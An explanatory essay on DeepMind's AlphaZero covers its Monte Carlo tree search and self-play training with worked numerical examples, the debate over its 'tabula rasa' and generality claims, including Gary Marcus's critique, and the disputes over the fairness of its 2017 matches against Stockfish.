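# AlphaZero and general intelligence: what a game-playing breakthrough does and does not show

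## What AlphaZero did and what was claimed for it

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, announced it in a preprint on 5 December 2017 and published a fuller account in the journal *Science* a year later. For each game, the program started with random moves and, by DeepMind's account, no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. Within hours or days it was stronger than a champion program. DeepMind presented this as evidence that one general method can reach superhuman skill at many hard tasks without learning from people. Some readers took it as a step towards machines with general intelligence. Others saw it as a known method run on a very large number of chips.

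The name AlphaZero causes some confusion because it refers both to the learning algorithm and to any of the three players the algorithm produced, one for each game.

### The three games

In chess, two players with sixteen pieces each try to trap the other's king on a board of 64 squares. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has the same aim but uses a board of 81 squares, and players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. All three are games of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position, and none of them involves luck.

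In principle a computer could play such a game perfectly by following every possible line to its end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains why this fails in practice. If a player has about *b* legal moves each turn and a game lasts about *d* turns, there are roughly *b* to the power *d* lines to check. For chess, *b* is about 35 and *d* about 80, which gives a number with more than 120 digits. For Go, they are about 250 and 150, which gives a number with about 360 digits. A program therefore has to take two shortcuts, and it must do both well to play well. It can stop partway down a line and estimate who is winning, and it can look only at the moves that seem promising.

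Board games attracted AI researchers because the rules are short and exact, the winner is clear, and human champions provide a standard for comparison. Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann all worked on chess machines or the theory behind them. Some also hoped that playing chess well would require a machine to do something like human thinking. Murray Campbell, an IBM computer scientist who helped build the chess machine Deep Blue, makes a more modest case in Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*. He says the games served the field well because they let researchers explore techniques, including those later used in AlphaZero.

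### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo Zero

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before. According to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second, and the company hired extra grandmasters to advise its engineers before the rematch. Deep Blue estimated who was winning using a formula that people had written by hand.

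Chess engines (programs that play chess) kept this design for the next twenty years and became far stronger than human players. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, uses the example of Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. The version of that time scored a position by adding up features its programmers had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each with a carefully tuned weight. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot change the decision. Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, worked in much the same way.

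This approach had not worked well for Go, because Go has far more moves to consider and nobody had managed to write a good formula for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo changed this by replacing the formula with neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the parameters to bring the next output closer. AlphaGo's networks took a board position, encoded as numbers, as input. Its policy network output a probability for each possible move, and its value network output an estimate of who would win.

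DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It matched the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which a program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. AlphaGo's network played against earlier versions of itself, which is called self-play, and scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This produced a stronger policy network, but the original one, which imitated people, worked better for choosing which moves to search in a real game. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because human players pick a more varied set of promising moves.

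AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind published the result in January 2016, and that March a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Forecasters had expected it to take at least another decade for a computer to beat a professional.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, no longer trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced it in October 2017. Its single network started with random parameters and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind calls AlphaGo Lee, and after three days it won a match against that version 100–0.

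The same paper reports evidence on whether human examples help. The researchers trained a second network of identical design to imitate expert moves. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and for the first hours it was also the stronger player, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was beating it. The test is narrow because the imitating network got no self-play afterwards, but it does show that a network can predict expert moves more accurately and still play worse. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement for general readers, made the grander claim that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

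Most statements about the strength of these programs use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts results into ratings. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. If the player is *d* points ahead, its expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50%, and a player 200 points ahead expects about 75%. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports both ratings and match results, so the formula can be checked. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was rated 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was rated 4,858. The 327-point gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of the 100 games they played. Ratings are comparable only within one game and one pool of players,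 and in top-level chess, where most games are draws, ratings are close together.

### AlphaZero

The AlphaZero preprint appeared less than two months after AlphaGo Zero, and the changes to the method were mostly removals. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws. Otherwise, DeepMind used the same type of network and nearly the same settings for all three games.

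It was not obvious that this would work. Silver and colleagues pointed out in the preprint that the network design suits Go unusually well, because Go depends mostly on which points are next to each other and its rules are the same everywhere on the board. In chess, by contrast, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row.

The headline results were the training times AlphaZero needed to overtake established programs. DeepMind estimated its rating during training from games played at one second per move. The *Science* paper repeats the exercise with one large change.

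| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: passed Stockfish after | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Shogi: passed Elmo after | less than 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Go: passed AlphaGo Lee after | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training in chess, shogi and Go | 9 hours, 12 hours, 34 hours | 9 hours, 12 hours, 13 days |

After training, AlphaZero also won longer matches against Stockfish, Elmo and a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Chess and shogi programmers soon disputed the match conditions.

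The four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish are easy to misread because they are clock time, with thousands of Google's specialised chips running in parallel. The full nine-hour chess run contained 44 million games, so AlphaZero had probably played about 19 million by the time it overtook Stockfish, more than any person could play in many lifetimes. Hours are also only loosely connected to learning. In the later Go run, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many training steps as in the earlier one (74,000 against 165,000), but took almost four times as long.

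### The wording of the claims

The preprint's main claims were that AlphaZero had learned "tabula rasa" (Latin for "blank slate"), that it was a "general-purpose" reinforcement learning algorithm, and that it had achieved "superhuman performance across many challenging domains".

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against other programs, not people, so calling it "superhuman" is an inference, though a safe one. Chess engines had been too strong for human players for years, Elmo belonged to a generation of shogi programs that had recently defeated human champions, and AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol. A program that beats these opponents should also beat any human player.

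A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced "domains" with "games" in the abstract of the *Science* version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which refers to "many challenging games". They made the same kind of change to their criticism of older chess programs, which the preprint had said could not be generalised to other *problems* without a lot of human work, by changing "problems" to "games". They kept "tabula rasa" but explained it as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". They also removed from the abstract the claim that AlphaZero had achieved its results within 24 hours, which would have been hard to reconcile with a Go player that now needed 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. The paper's closing sentence describes the results as a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game", which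 is still an ambitious goal but is limited to games.

DeepMind claimed more in public than in the journal. The day before the paper appeared, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) announced in *AlphaZero* that the program had become the "strongest player in history" in each of the three games. They also said that AI systems which master one skill often fail when the task changes even slightly, and called AlphaZero's mastery of three games "an important step towards overcoming this problem". This is a different claim from the one in the journal, and the experiment did not measure the kind of flexibility it describes. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so no trained player ever had to cope with a changed task.

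Campbell, who was outside DeepMind, praised the work for having "in effect, closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2018). DeepMind was drier in its own technical description, calling AlphaZero "a more generic version" of AlphaGo Zero.

Accounts of AlphaZero tend to run four claims together, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject the next.

One claim is that AlphaZero started from nothing. Its network's parameters were random at first, but the preprint lists what DeepMind supplied, including perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program used to work out the consequences of moves before making them. Whether "blank slate" is a fair description depends on how much of the program's skill came from these inputs and from the design of the search.

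Another claim is that AlphaZero was the strongest player. This claim is based on particular matches, so it depends on which versions of the opposing programs played, on what hardware, and how much time they had. It is also a much stronger claim than "superhuman", because several chess programs were already superhuman.

Another claim is that AlphaZero was a scientific breakthrough. Assessing this requires comparing it with earlier research, especially AlphaGo Zero, and it is hard to separate the contribution of new ideas from that of computing power. Campbell's remark does not settle the question, since a chapter of research can close when existing methods solve its last problem.

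The claim that matters most for expectations about AI is that AlphaZero was general. There is direct evidence for this in one sense, because the same algorithm, almost unaltered, learned three games that had previously needed three kinds of specialist program. But the chess player it produced could not play shogi, and neither paper reports tests of the algorithm outside board games with perfect information and known rules.

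## How AlphaZero learns, and how much it was given

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that uses those evaluations to look ahead. During training, the search finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone, and the network learns to pick those moves itself, which improves the next search. This process matters for the "blank slate" claim because anything the program did not learn from its own games had to come from DeepMind's engineers.

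### From a position to a judgement

AlphaZero first turns a chess position into a stack of 8-by-8 grids of numbers. One grid has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Each side has six such grids, one for each type of piece. Two more record whether the position has occurred before, because a third occurrence makes the game a draw. Silver and colleagues gave the network these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. They added seven grids for the player's colour, the number of moves so far, the right to castle and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 119. Go has one kind of piece and few special rules, so the network needs only 17 grids for it.

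Most of the network's layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small pattern detector at every point on the board. If the network learns to recognise a pattern in one corner, it can recognise it in the others too.

The network has two outputs, which the preprint writes as (**p**, *v*). The value *v* estimates the result of the game for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The policy **p** gives a probability for every move. In chess it covers 4,672 moves. Each of the 64 squares a piece might start from has 56 moves along a line or diagonal, 8 knight jumps and 9 ways for a pawn to promote to something other than a queen. Nearly all of these moves are illegal in any one position, so the program sets the probabilities of the illegal ones to zero and scales up the rest.

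### Searching for a move

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, although the network could play without one by always choosing the move it gives the highest probability. In training, each search makes 800 passes, called simulations, which together take about 40 milliseconds in chess. Each simulation normally adds one position to a tree of possible continuations.

A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves that are already in the tree. Wherever it has a choice, it takes the move with the highest score, *Q* + *U*, where

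*U* = *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. *P* is the move's prior, the probability the network first gave it. *n* is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and *N* is the total for all the moves available in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

*Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has not yet tried much. *U* shrinks as *n* grows, so the search does not keep choosing a move just because its prior is high. *U* also rises slowly as *N* grows, so the search becomes more likely to return to a move it has neglected.

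When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it stops and the network evaluates the position. The program stores the network's probabilities for the next moves and passes *v* back up the path, updating each move's average and visit count. The sign of *v* flips at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the game is over in the new position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

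Earlier versions of this search had no value network. They evaluated a new position by playing the game out from it with random or quickly chosen moves, which is why the name includes "Monte Carlo". Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that the name has become a misnomer, since AlphaZero has no such playouts. The older selection formula also lacked *P*. Its exploration bonus depended only on visit counts, so it gave every untried move the same priority. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a good prior greatly reduces the amount of search needed.

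AlphaZero also differs from alpha-beta search in that it averages many evaluations. Alpha-beta search relies on the evaluation at the end of a single line, so one bad error can decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks better because the errors in many evaluations tend to cancel out.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, that *c* is 1, and that the search has made 100 visits so far. The square root of *N* is then 10.

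| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *n* | Average value *Q* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 6/71 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.05 | 3/26 = 0.12 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.47 |

The network gave C a low prior probability, and only five simulations have tried it. But those simulations returned good values, so C has by far the highest score and the search chooses it next. If the averages never changed, the search would choose C almost 400 times in a row before B's score, which rises with √*N*, caught up.

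In a real search the averages change, because further visits to C explore the opponent's replies, some of which may be strong. Suppose that after 800 simulations the counts are 200 for A, 100 for B and 500 for C. The formula tends to even out the scores of the moves it keeps visiting, so these counts imply that C's average is now only about 0.08 above the other two, down from 0.20 above A and 0.25 above B. C was a better move than the network had initially rated it, though not by as much as the first few visits suggested.

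Dividing the counts by 800 gives the search's policy, which DeepMind calls **π**. It is 0.25 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.625 for C, compared with the network's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training then moves the network's policy towards **π**, so the network should give C a higher prior in this position and similar ones. The search will then start with C, which previously took dozens of simulations to find.

### Learning from the search

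In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, so in the example it would play C five times in eight. It also mixes random noise into the priors for the position on the board, so that every legal move has some chance of a visit even if the network gives it a very low prior. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise had a weight of one quarter. Without these measures, the program could keep playing the same few lines against itself and never learn that they were bad.

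When the game ends, the program scores it as *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game becomes a training example that consists of the position, the search policy **π** and the result *z* from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network had put the position in the example at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. Had the game ended in a draw, it would be only 0.01. The second term compares the network's policy with the search's. With natural logarithms it starts at about 1.72 in the example and would fall to 0.90 if the network matched **π** exactly. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising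 individual positions. (Its *c* is a different constant from the one in the search.)

A single game result is a noisy measure of how good a position is, since a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, and over so many examples the best the network can do is predict the average result of similar positions.

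As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a newly trained network to generate training games only if that network had won at least 55% of its games against the current best one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters.

### Why the loop improves play

AlphaZero can become superhuman by copying itself because its network learns to copy the search, which plays better than the network alone. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the method as a form of policy iteration, a classic procedure that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. The search supplies the better moves, and games played with the search show how good the positions are.

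*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves on the network's policy because it concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more formal account. It proves that the visit counts produced by DeepMind's hand-designed selection formula closely track the solution to a standard optimisation problem, which is to choose the move probabilities that maximise expected value minus a penalty for straying from the network's original probabilities. As the visits mount up, the penalty matters less relative to the values. This explains why, in the example, **π** moved a long way towards C but still left A, the network's original top choice, with a quarter of the probability.

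All this depends on the network's value estimates being useful, but at the start of training they are effectively random because the network's parameters are random. The only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who has won once a game is over. The network can therefore learn first about positions near the end of a game, which are only a few moves from the result. Once its estimates for those positions are reasonably accurate, searches from a few moves earlier can reach them and use those estimates. The network then learns to evaluate progressively earlier positions, back towards the opening.

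Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum, since the program starts against another beginner and faces harder examples as it improves. AlphaGo Zero's games during its three-day training run fit this description. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human novice, by 19 hours it had grasped the basics of which groups of stones live or die, and at 70 hours it was fighting several complicated battles at once. Plaat also credits the curriculum with cutting training time from months for AlphaGo to days for AlphaGo Zero. That claim is harder to accept because DeepMind changed the network, the search and the training data between the two programs.

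Policy iteration is certain to improve play only if the program can store its policy and values exactly. A neural network can only approximate them, so experiments have to show whether the loop works in practice. Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that all their independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result was not luck. Researchers elsewhere found AlphaGo Zero hard to reproduce. Plaat attributes this to the many settings that have to be right, whose values DeepMind published without always explaining them.

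### How much the network absorbs

AlphaZero keeps searching after training is over, so its skill is not all in the network. DeepMind tested the network of the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero on its own by having it play its most probable move without any search. It was rated 3,055 Elo, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which is remarkable for a player that never looks ahead. The full program was rated 5,185. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The formula is not reliable for gaps this large, but the search is plainly responsible for a large part of the playing strength.

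*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar drop when AlphaZero plays from its policy alone, and concludes that the network learns a policy just good enough to guide a search. In one position, the network's policy picked a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, studied more directly what the network learns from the search. They trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. In some of the programs, they added a hand-written module to the search that flagged urgent moves, such as blocking a row that was about to reach five. The network never received the module's output, so it could learn about these moves only by imitating the searches and playing the resulting games.

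The researchers then switched the module off and tested how often each program found a necessary defence. In Gomoku, programs trained without the module found it 13.8% of the time, and those trained with it 26.3%. In Go the figures were 0.6% and 33.8%. So the network had learned something from the search, but it had missed a lot, since switching the module back on raised the score to nearly 100% in both games (as it was bound to do, because the module then dictated the move). What the network learned helped mainly on familiar kinds of position, where training with the module added 17.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues used only 40 rounds of training and 32 simulations per move in their tests, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much networks learned from search in DeepMind's far larger runs.

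### What DeepMind admits to supplying

The preprint lists five items of "domain knowledge" and states that AlphaZero used no others.

1. The input and the move encoding are laid out as grids, to match the board.
2. The program has perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise when a game has ended and to score it.
3. The rules also shape the encoding. The input has grids for castling, repetition and moves without progress, and the output reflects how pieces move, how they promote and, in shogi, how they return to the board.
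4. The typical number of legal moves in each game sets the amount of random noise in the search.
5. Games have a maximum length, based on how long they usually last. Chess and shogi games that exceed it count as draws, and Go games are scored under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply even when the players have not settled their boundaries.

None of this is advice about how to play well. The encoding has separate grids for queens and knights, but nothing in it indicates that a queen is worth more. Stockfish, by contrast, had piece values, a book of opening moves and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six or seven pieces. DeepMind withheld such advice in Go too. Earlier Go programs all had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is nearly always a terrible move. AlphaGo Zero had no such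 rule and had to learn this by losing games.

Some of the items probably made little difference. When DeepMind replaced the grid encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost the same. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight training positions out of every one. AlphaZero did not, but it still won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because AlphaZero also used twice as many positions in each training step, but it does suggest that a program can manage without this knowledge if it has enough data.

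Exact knowledge of the rules helps AlphaZero much more. People also have to be told the rules before they can play, but a person who thinks five moves ahead has to picture the resulting position and may get it wrong. AlphaZero computes it without error, hundreds of times per move. It uses the rules as an exact simulator of the world it acts in. DeepMind later showed that a program can reach AlphaZero's level without being given such a simulator, with MuZero, which learns the rules it plans with.

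The list does not include the tree search, the size of the network, the learning rates or the constant *c*. The AlphaGo Zero paper explains that its version of the list covers the knowledge someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The search does not count as domain knowledge by that criterion, because it stays the same from one game to the next.

The "tabula rasa" claim in *Science* rests on the same reasoning. Silver and colleagues cite the algorithm's success in several games as evidence that it contains no knowledge specific to any of them. The search settings support this argument. DeepMind tuned them automatically to improve AlphaGo Zero's play at Go, then reused them for chess and shogi, so they are very unlikely to contain chess knowledge. But success in three board games cannot rule out knowledge that is useful in board games generally.

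### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, centred his criticism on that gap. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together as a test of an old dispute in philosophy. Nativists, such as Plato and Noam Chomsky, hold that much of the mind's equipment is inborn, while empiricists, such as John Locke, hold that knowledge comes from experience.

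He starts with a formula, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), in which what a person or machine can do depends on its innate algorithms *a*, its innate ways of representing things *r*, its innate knowledge *k* and its experience *e*. "Innate" here means present before any learning. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward, so it would have to get everything else from experience.

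He then goes through what DeepMind built in. The system had tree search from the first game and did not learn it through play. The search counts towards both *a* and *r*, since it is a procedure that works on a particular structure, the tree of moves and countermoves. DeepMind also chose the convolutional layers, which embody the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears, and supplied the rules and the shape of the board. Even the decision to use the board's symmetry in Go and not in chess required someone who knew how the games differ. Marcus adds that most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors, including Fan Hui, knew Go well.

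Marcus then compares AlphaZero with a program that DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play Atari video games. That program received the pixels on the screen and the score, and could operate a joystick and a fire button. Marcus considers it closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero because it started without the rules of any game, had no game-specific representation of what was happening, did not exploit symmetries to multiply its training data and, most importantly in his view, had no tree search.

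If learning from a blank slate were the key to mastering Go, the Atari program, which had less built in, should have been the better candidate. Marcus thinks it plausible that the Atari program could not have reached the top level without changes, and infers that AlphaGo succeeded partly because of its extra built-in structure. He therefore takes these programs to illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", which is the opposite of the lesson DeepMind drew.

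Marcus accurately describes what was built in, and the figures for AlphaGo Zero with and without search support the importance he gives to tree search. His Atari comparison is weaker. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go, saw it fail and did not publish the failure, but he presents no evidence of this. Even if it would have failed, the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. For example, the Atari program learned one-player games without self-play. It also had convolutional layers, so it too had some built-in structure.

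Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He says his argument that AI in general needs more innate structure is weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many kinds of problem.

### A blank slate with a search engine attached

No learning system can meet Marcus's definition of a blank slate, a problem he partly acknowledges. He cites mathematical results showing that neither *a* nor *r* can be zero in any system that learns. One of these, the "no free lunch" theorem, establishes that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so every learner has to favour some solutions over others. It is therefore unsurprising that AlphaZero was not a blank slate in this sense.

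The philosopher Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that serious empiricists never held that view. Locke's blank slate was empty of ideas, but he assumed that people are born with faculties, such as memory, for working with the ideas they acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* likewise calls the literal blank slate "incoherent", and describes the modern disagreement as being over whether the mind has dedicated systems for particular domains or flexible systems that serve many. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* applies this distinction to machines, defining a system as nativist if it starts with any domain-specific features and empiricist if it starts with only general ones.

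On this view, the important question is how specialised AlphaZero's built-in machinery was. Buckner considers tree search compatible with empiricism if it works equally well in many other domains. He says the same of convolution, since many kinds of data besides pictures of boards have patterns that recur in different places. He calls DeepMind's configuration of the convolutional layers specifically for Go "more suspect".

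The AlphaGo Zero paper largely answers that last worry. Silver and colleagues based the network on the best designs then available for image recognition, and AlphaZero later used the same type of network for chess, to which it is less suited. The design mattered a great deal. In one experiment, they trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and combined each with the same search. Switching to the newer kind of convolutional network from image recognition raised the rating by over 600 Elo points, and having one network produce both policy and value added about 600 more. Yet neither change involves any knowledge of Go. Both came from general engineering skill that greatly improved play in a particular game, a category that people tend to overlook when they argue about what was "built in" and what was "learned".

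It is harder to say whether the tree search meets Buckner's condition. AlphaZero's version of the search needs a program that can compute the exact result of any move and determine who has won at the end. Such a program can be written for chess, shogi, Go, many other games and some problems in mathematics and computing, but not for most of everyday life. The search is therefore far more general than a table of piece values but far less general than memory. It is reasonable to call it a prior for a class of games, meaning a built-in assumption about the kind of problem AlphaZero will face, though it contains no strategy for any game in the class.

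DeepMind's claim holds as the *Science* paper states it, which is that AlphaZero learned without human games or human advice on how to play, apart from the rules. Its preferences among legal moves all come from its own games, except for what the search can work out from the rules. That was new for a chess program of this strength, and Marcus does not dispute it. But the starting point mattered more than the phrase "tabula rasa" suggests. People chose the search, the network and the form of the problem, and they chose well, after decades of research on game-playing programs.

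The two sides disagree less about where the approach applies than their rhetoric suggests. The AlphaGo Zero paper's technical appendix describes it as most directly applicable to games of perfect information that are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Marcus expects the same approach to be enough for superhuman play in such games if they also involve no chance and have a fixed set of distinct moves. He doubts that it would be enough for some other games, "let alone for cognitive tasks generally".

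## Whether the matches were a fair test

DeepMind based its claim that AlphaZero had become the strongest player in each of its three games on matches it ran itself, on its own machines and with settings it chose. Chess and shogi programmers objected to the first matches, which appeared in the December 2017 preprint, and some of their objections were sound. A year later DeepMind published a longer rematch that addressed most of the objections, and AlphaZero won again. By then volunteers had rebuilt the method and entered it in public tournaments, whose results give a better idea of which parts of AlphaZero made it strong.

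### The 2017 matches

AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 25 of its 50 games with white, which moves first, but only 3 of its 50 with black. Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation) and had 1 GB of memory for its hash table, a store of positions it had already searched. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural-network arithmetic.

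Those games all began from the normal starting position. DeepMind also ran twelve 100-game matches against Stockfish from popular human openings, in which AlphaZero won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games against Elmo, lost 8 and drew 2. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The Go match raised fewer questions about fairness because both programs were DeepMind's and ran on the same kind of machine.

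### What the chess score was worth

With half a point for each draw, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish. Under the Elo formula, a score of *s* corresponds to a rating lead of 400 · log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)), so 64% is a lead of about 100 points. That is a clear margin, but small enough that the match conditions could matter, since the two programs would be equally strong if those conditions had lowered Stockfish's performance by 100 points.

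On the other hand, draws compress the Elo scale, because every draw pulls both players' scores towards 50%. AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 chess games and won the other 28, which gave it a score of only 64%. It could not have earned a bigger lead without turning some of the draws into wins. Draws are rare in shogi, where AlphaZero's 91% score against Elmo corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. Because strong chess programs draw most of their games, this larger lead does not mean that AlphaZero was four times as dominant in shogi.

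### The objections

In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Lejeune listed four handicaps for Stockfish: the fixed time per move, the small hash table, the old version and the lack of an opening book. He estimated that Stockfish would have been 100 points stronger without them, which would have wiped out AlphaZero's lead. The 100-point figure is a guess, and the handicaps were not equally serious.

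Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the fixed minute per move. In most tournaments, players get a total amount of time for the game and decide how to divide it among their moves. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making the program identify critical moments and use more time on them, which it could not do under DeepMind's rules. Romstad expected this to weaken the program significantly. He also complained that Stockfish was running on far more threads than its developers had properly tested.

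Another objection was that Stockfish's hash table was too small. The table lets an engine reuse earlier work when different orders of moves lead to the same position, but once it is full, new entries overwrite old ones. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, pointed out in Lejeune's thread that Stockfish was searching 70 million positions per second at about 10 bytes each, so it was overwriting the whole table roughly once a second in searches that lasted a minute. He called this "a pretty serious error" and thought 32 or 64 GB would have been suitable.

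H. G. Muller, another member of the forum, doubted that the small table mattered so much. He reckoned that an engine loses little strength until it has overfilled the table about ten times, which would take 14 seconds here. In the rest of the minute the overfilling would double twice, losing the engine 5 to 8 Elo points each time, or 10 to 16 in all. Neither man posted measurements for this set-up, but if Muller was roughly right, the small table explains no more than about a sixth of AlphaZero's lead. Albert Silver (2018), who is not DeepMind's David Silver, overstated the problem in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, a ChessBase article that gives the size of the table as 32 MB, about a thirtieth of the real figure.

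Stockfish 8 was a year old by the time of the preprint, and Lejeune rated the latest development version about 40 points higher. DeepMind openly described its opponent as the 2016 champion, but beating a year-old program is weaker evidence that AlphaZero was the best than beating the latest version would have been.

An opening book is a collection of prepared moves an engine can play without searching. Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the rival engine Komodo, argued that the match would have been closer with one, because Stockfish's developers had optimised it for games that start from a book. AlphaZero had no book either, but it had played 44 million training games from the starting position, and Lejeune considered what it had learned about openings equivalent to a book. Eelco de Groot replied in the thread that recognising familiar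 patterns is a normal part of how an engine evaluates positions. That seems right, and the twelve opening matches suggest the effect was modest, since AlphaZero still scored 61% in them. But they are not a severe test, because AlphaZero had often played those openings in training.

Nakamura also said that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop. Both claims were wrong. The thousands of TPUs were for training, while the match used four, and Stockfish's 64 threads were far more than a laptop had. Silver and colleagues later compared one of the four TPUs to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, and Albert Silver noted that a $1,200 consumer card performed about as well.

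Nakamura's complaint still points to a real difficulty, because there is no agreed way to make the hardware equal. Stockfish could not use a TPU, and AlphaZero's large network would have been very slow on ordinary processors. Equalizing price, electricity use or the number of positions searched would produce three different matches. The last would have heavily favored AlphaZero, which searched 80,000 positions per second, far fewer than Stockfish.

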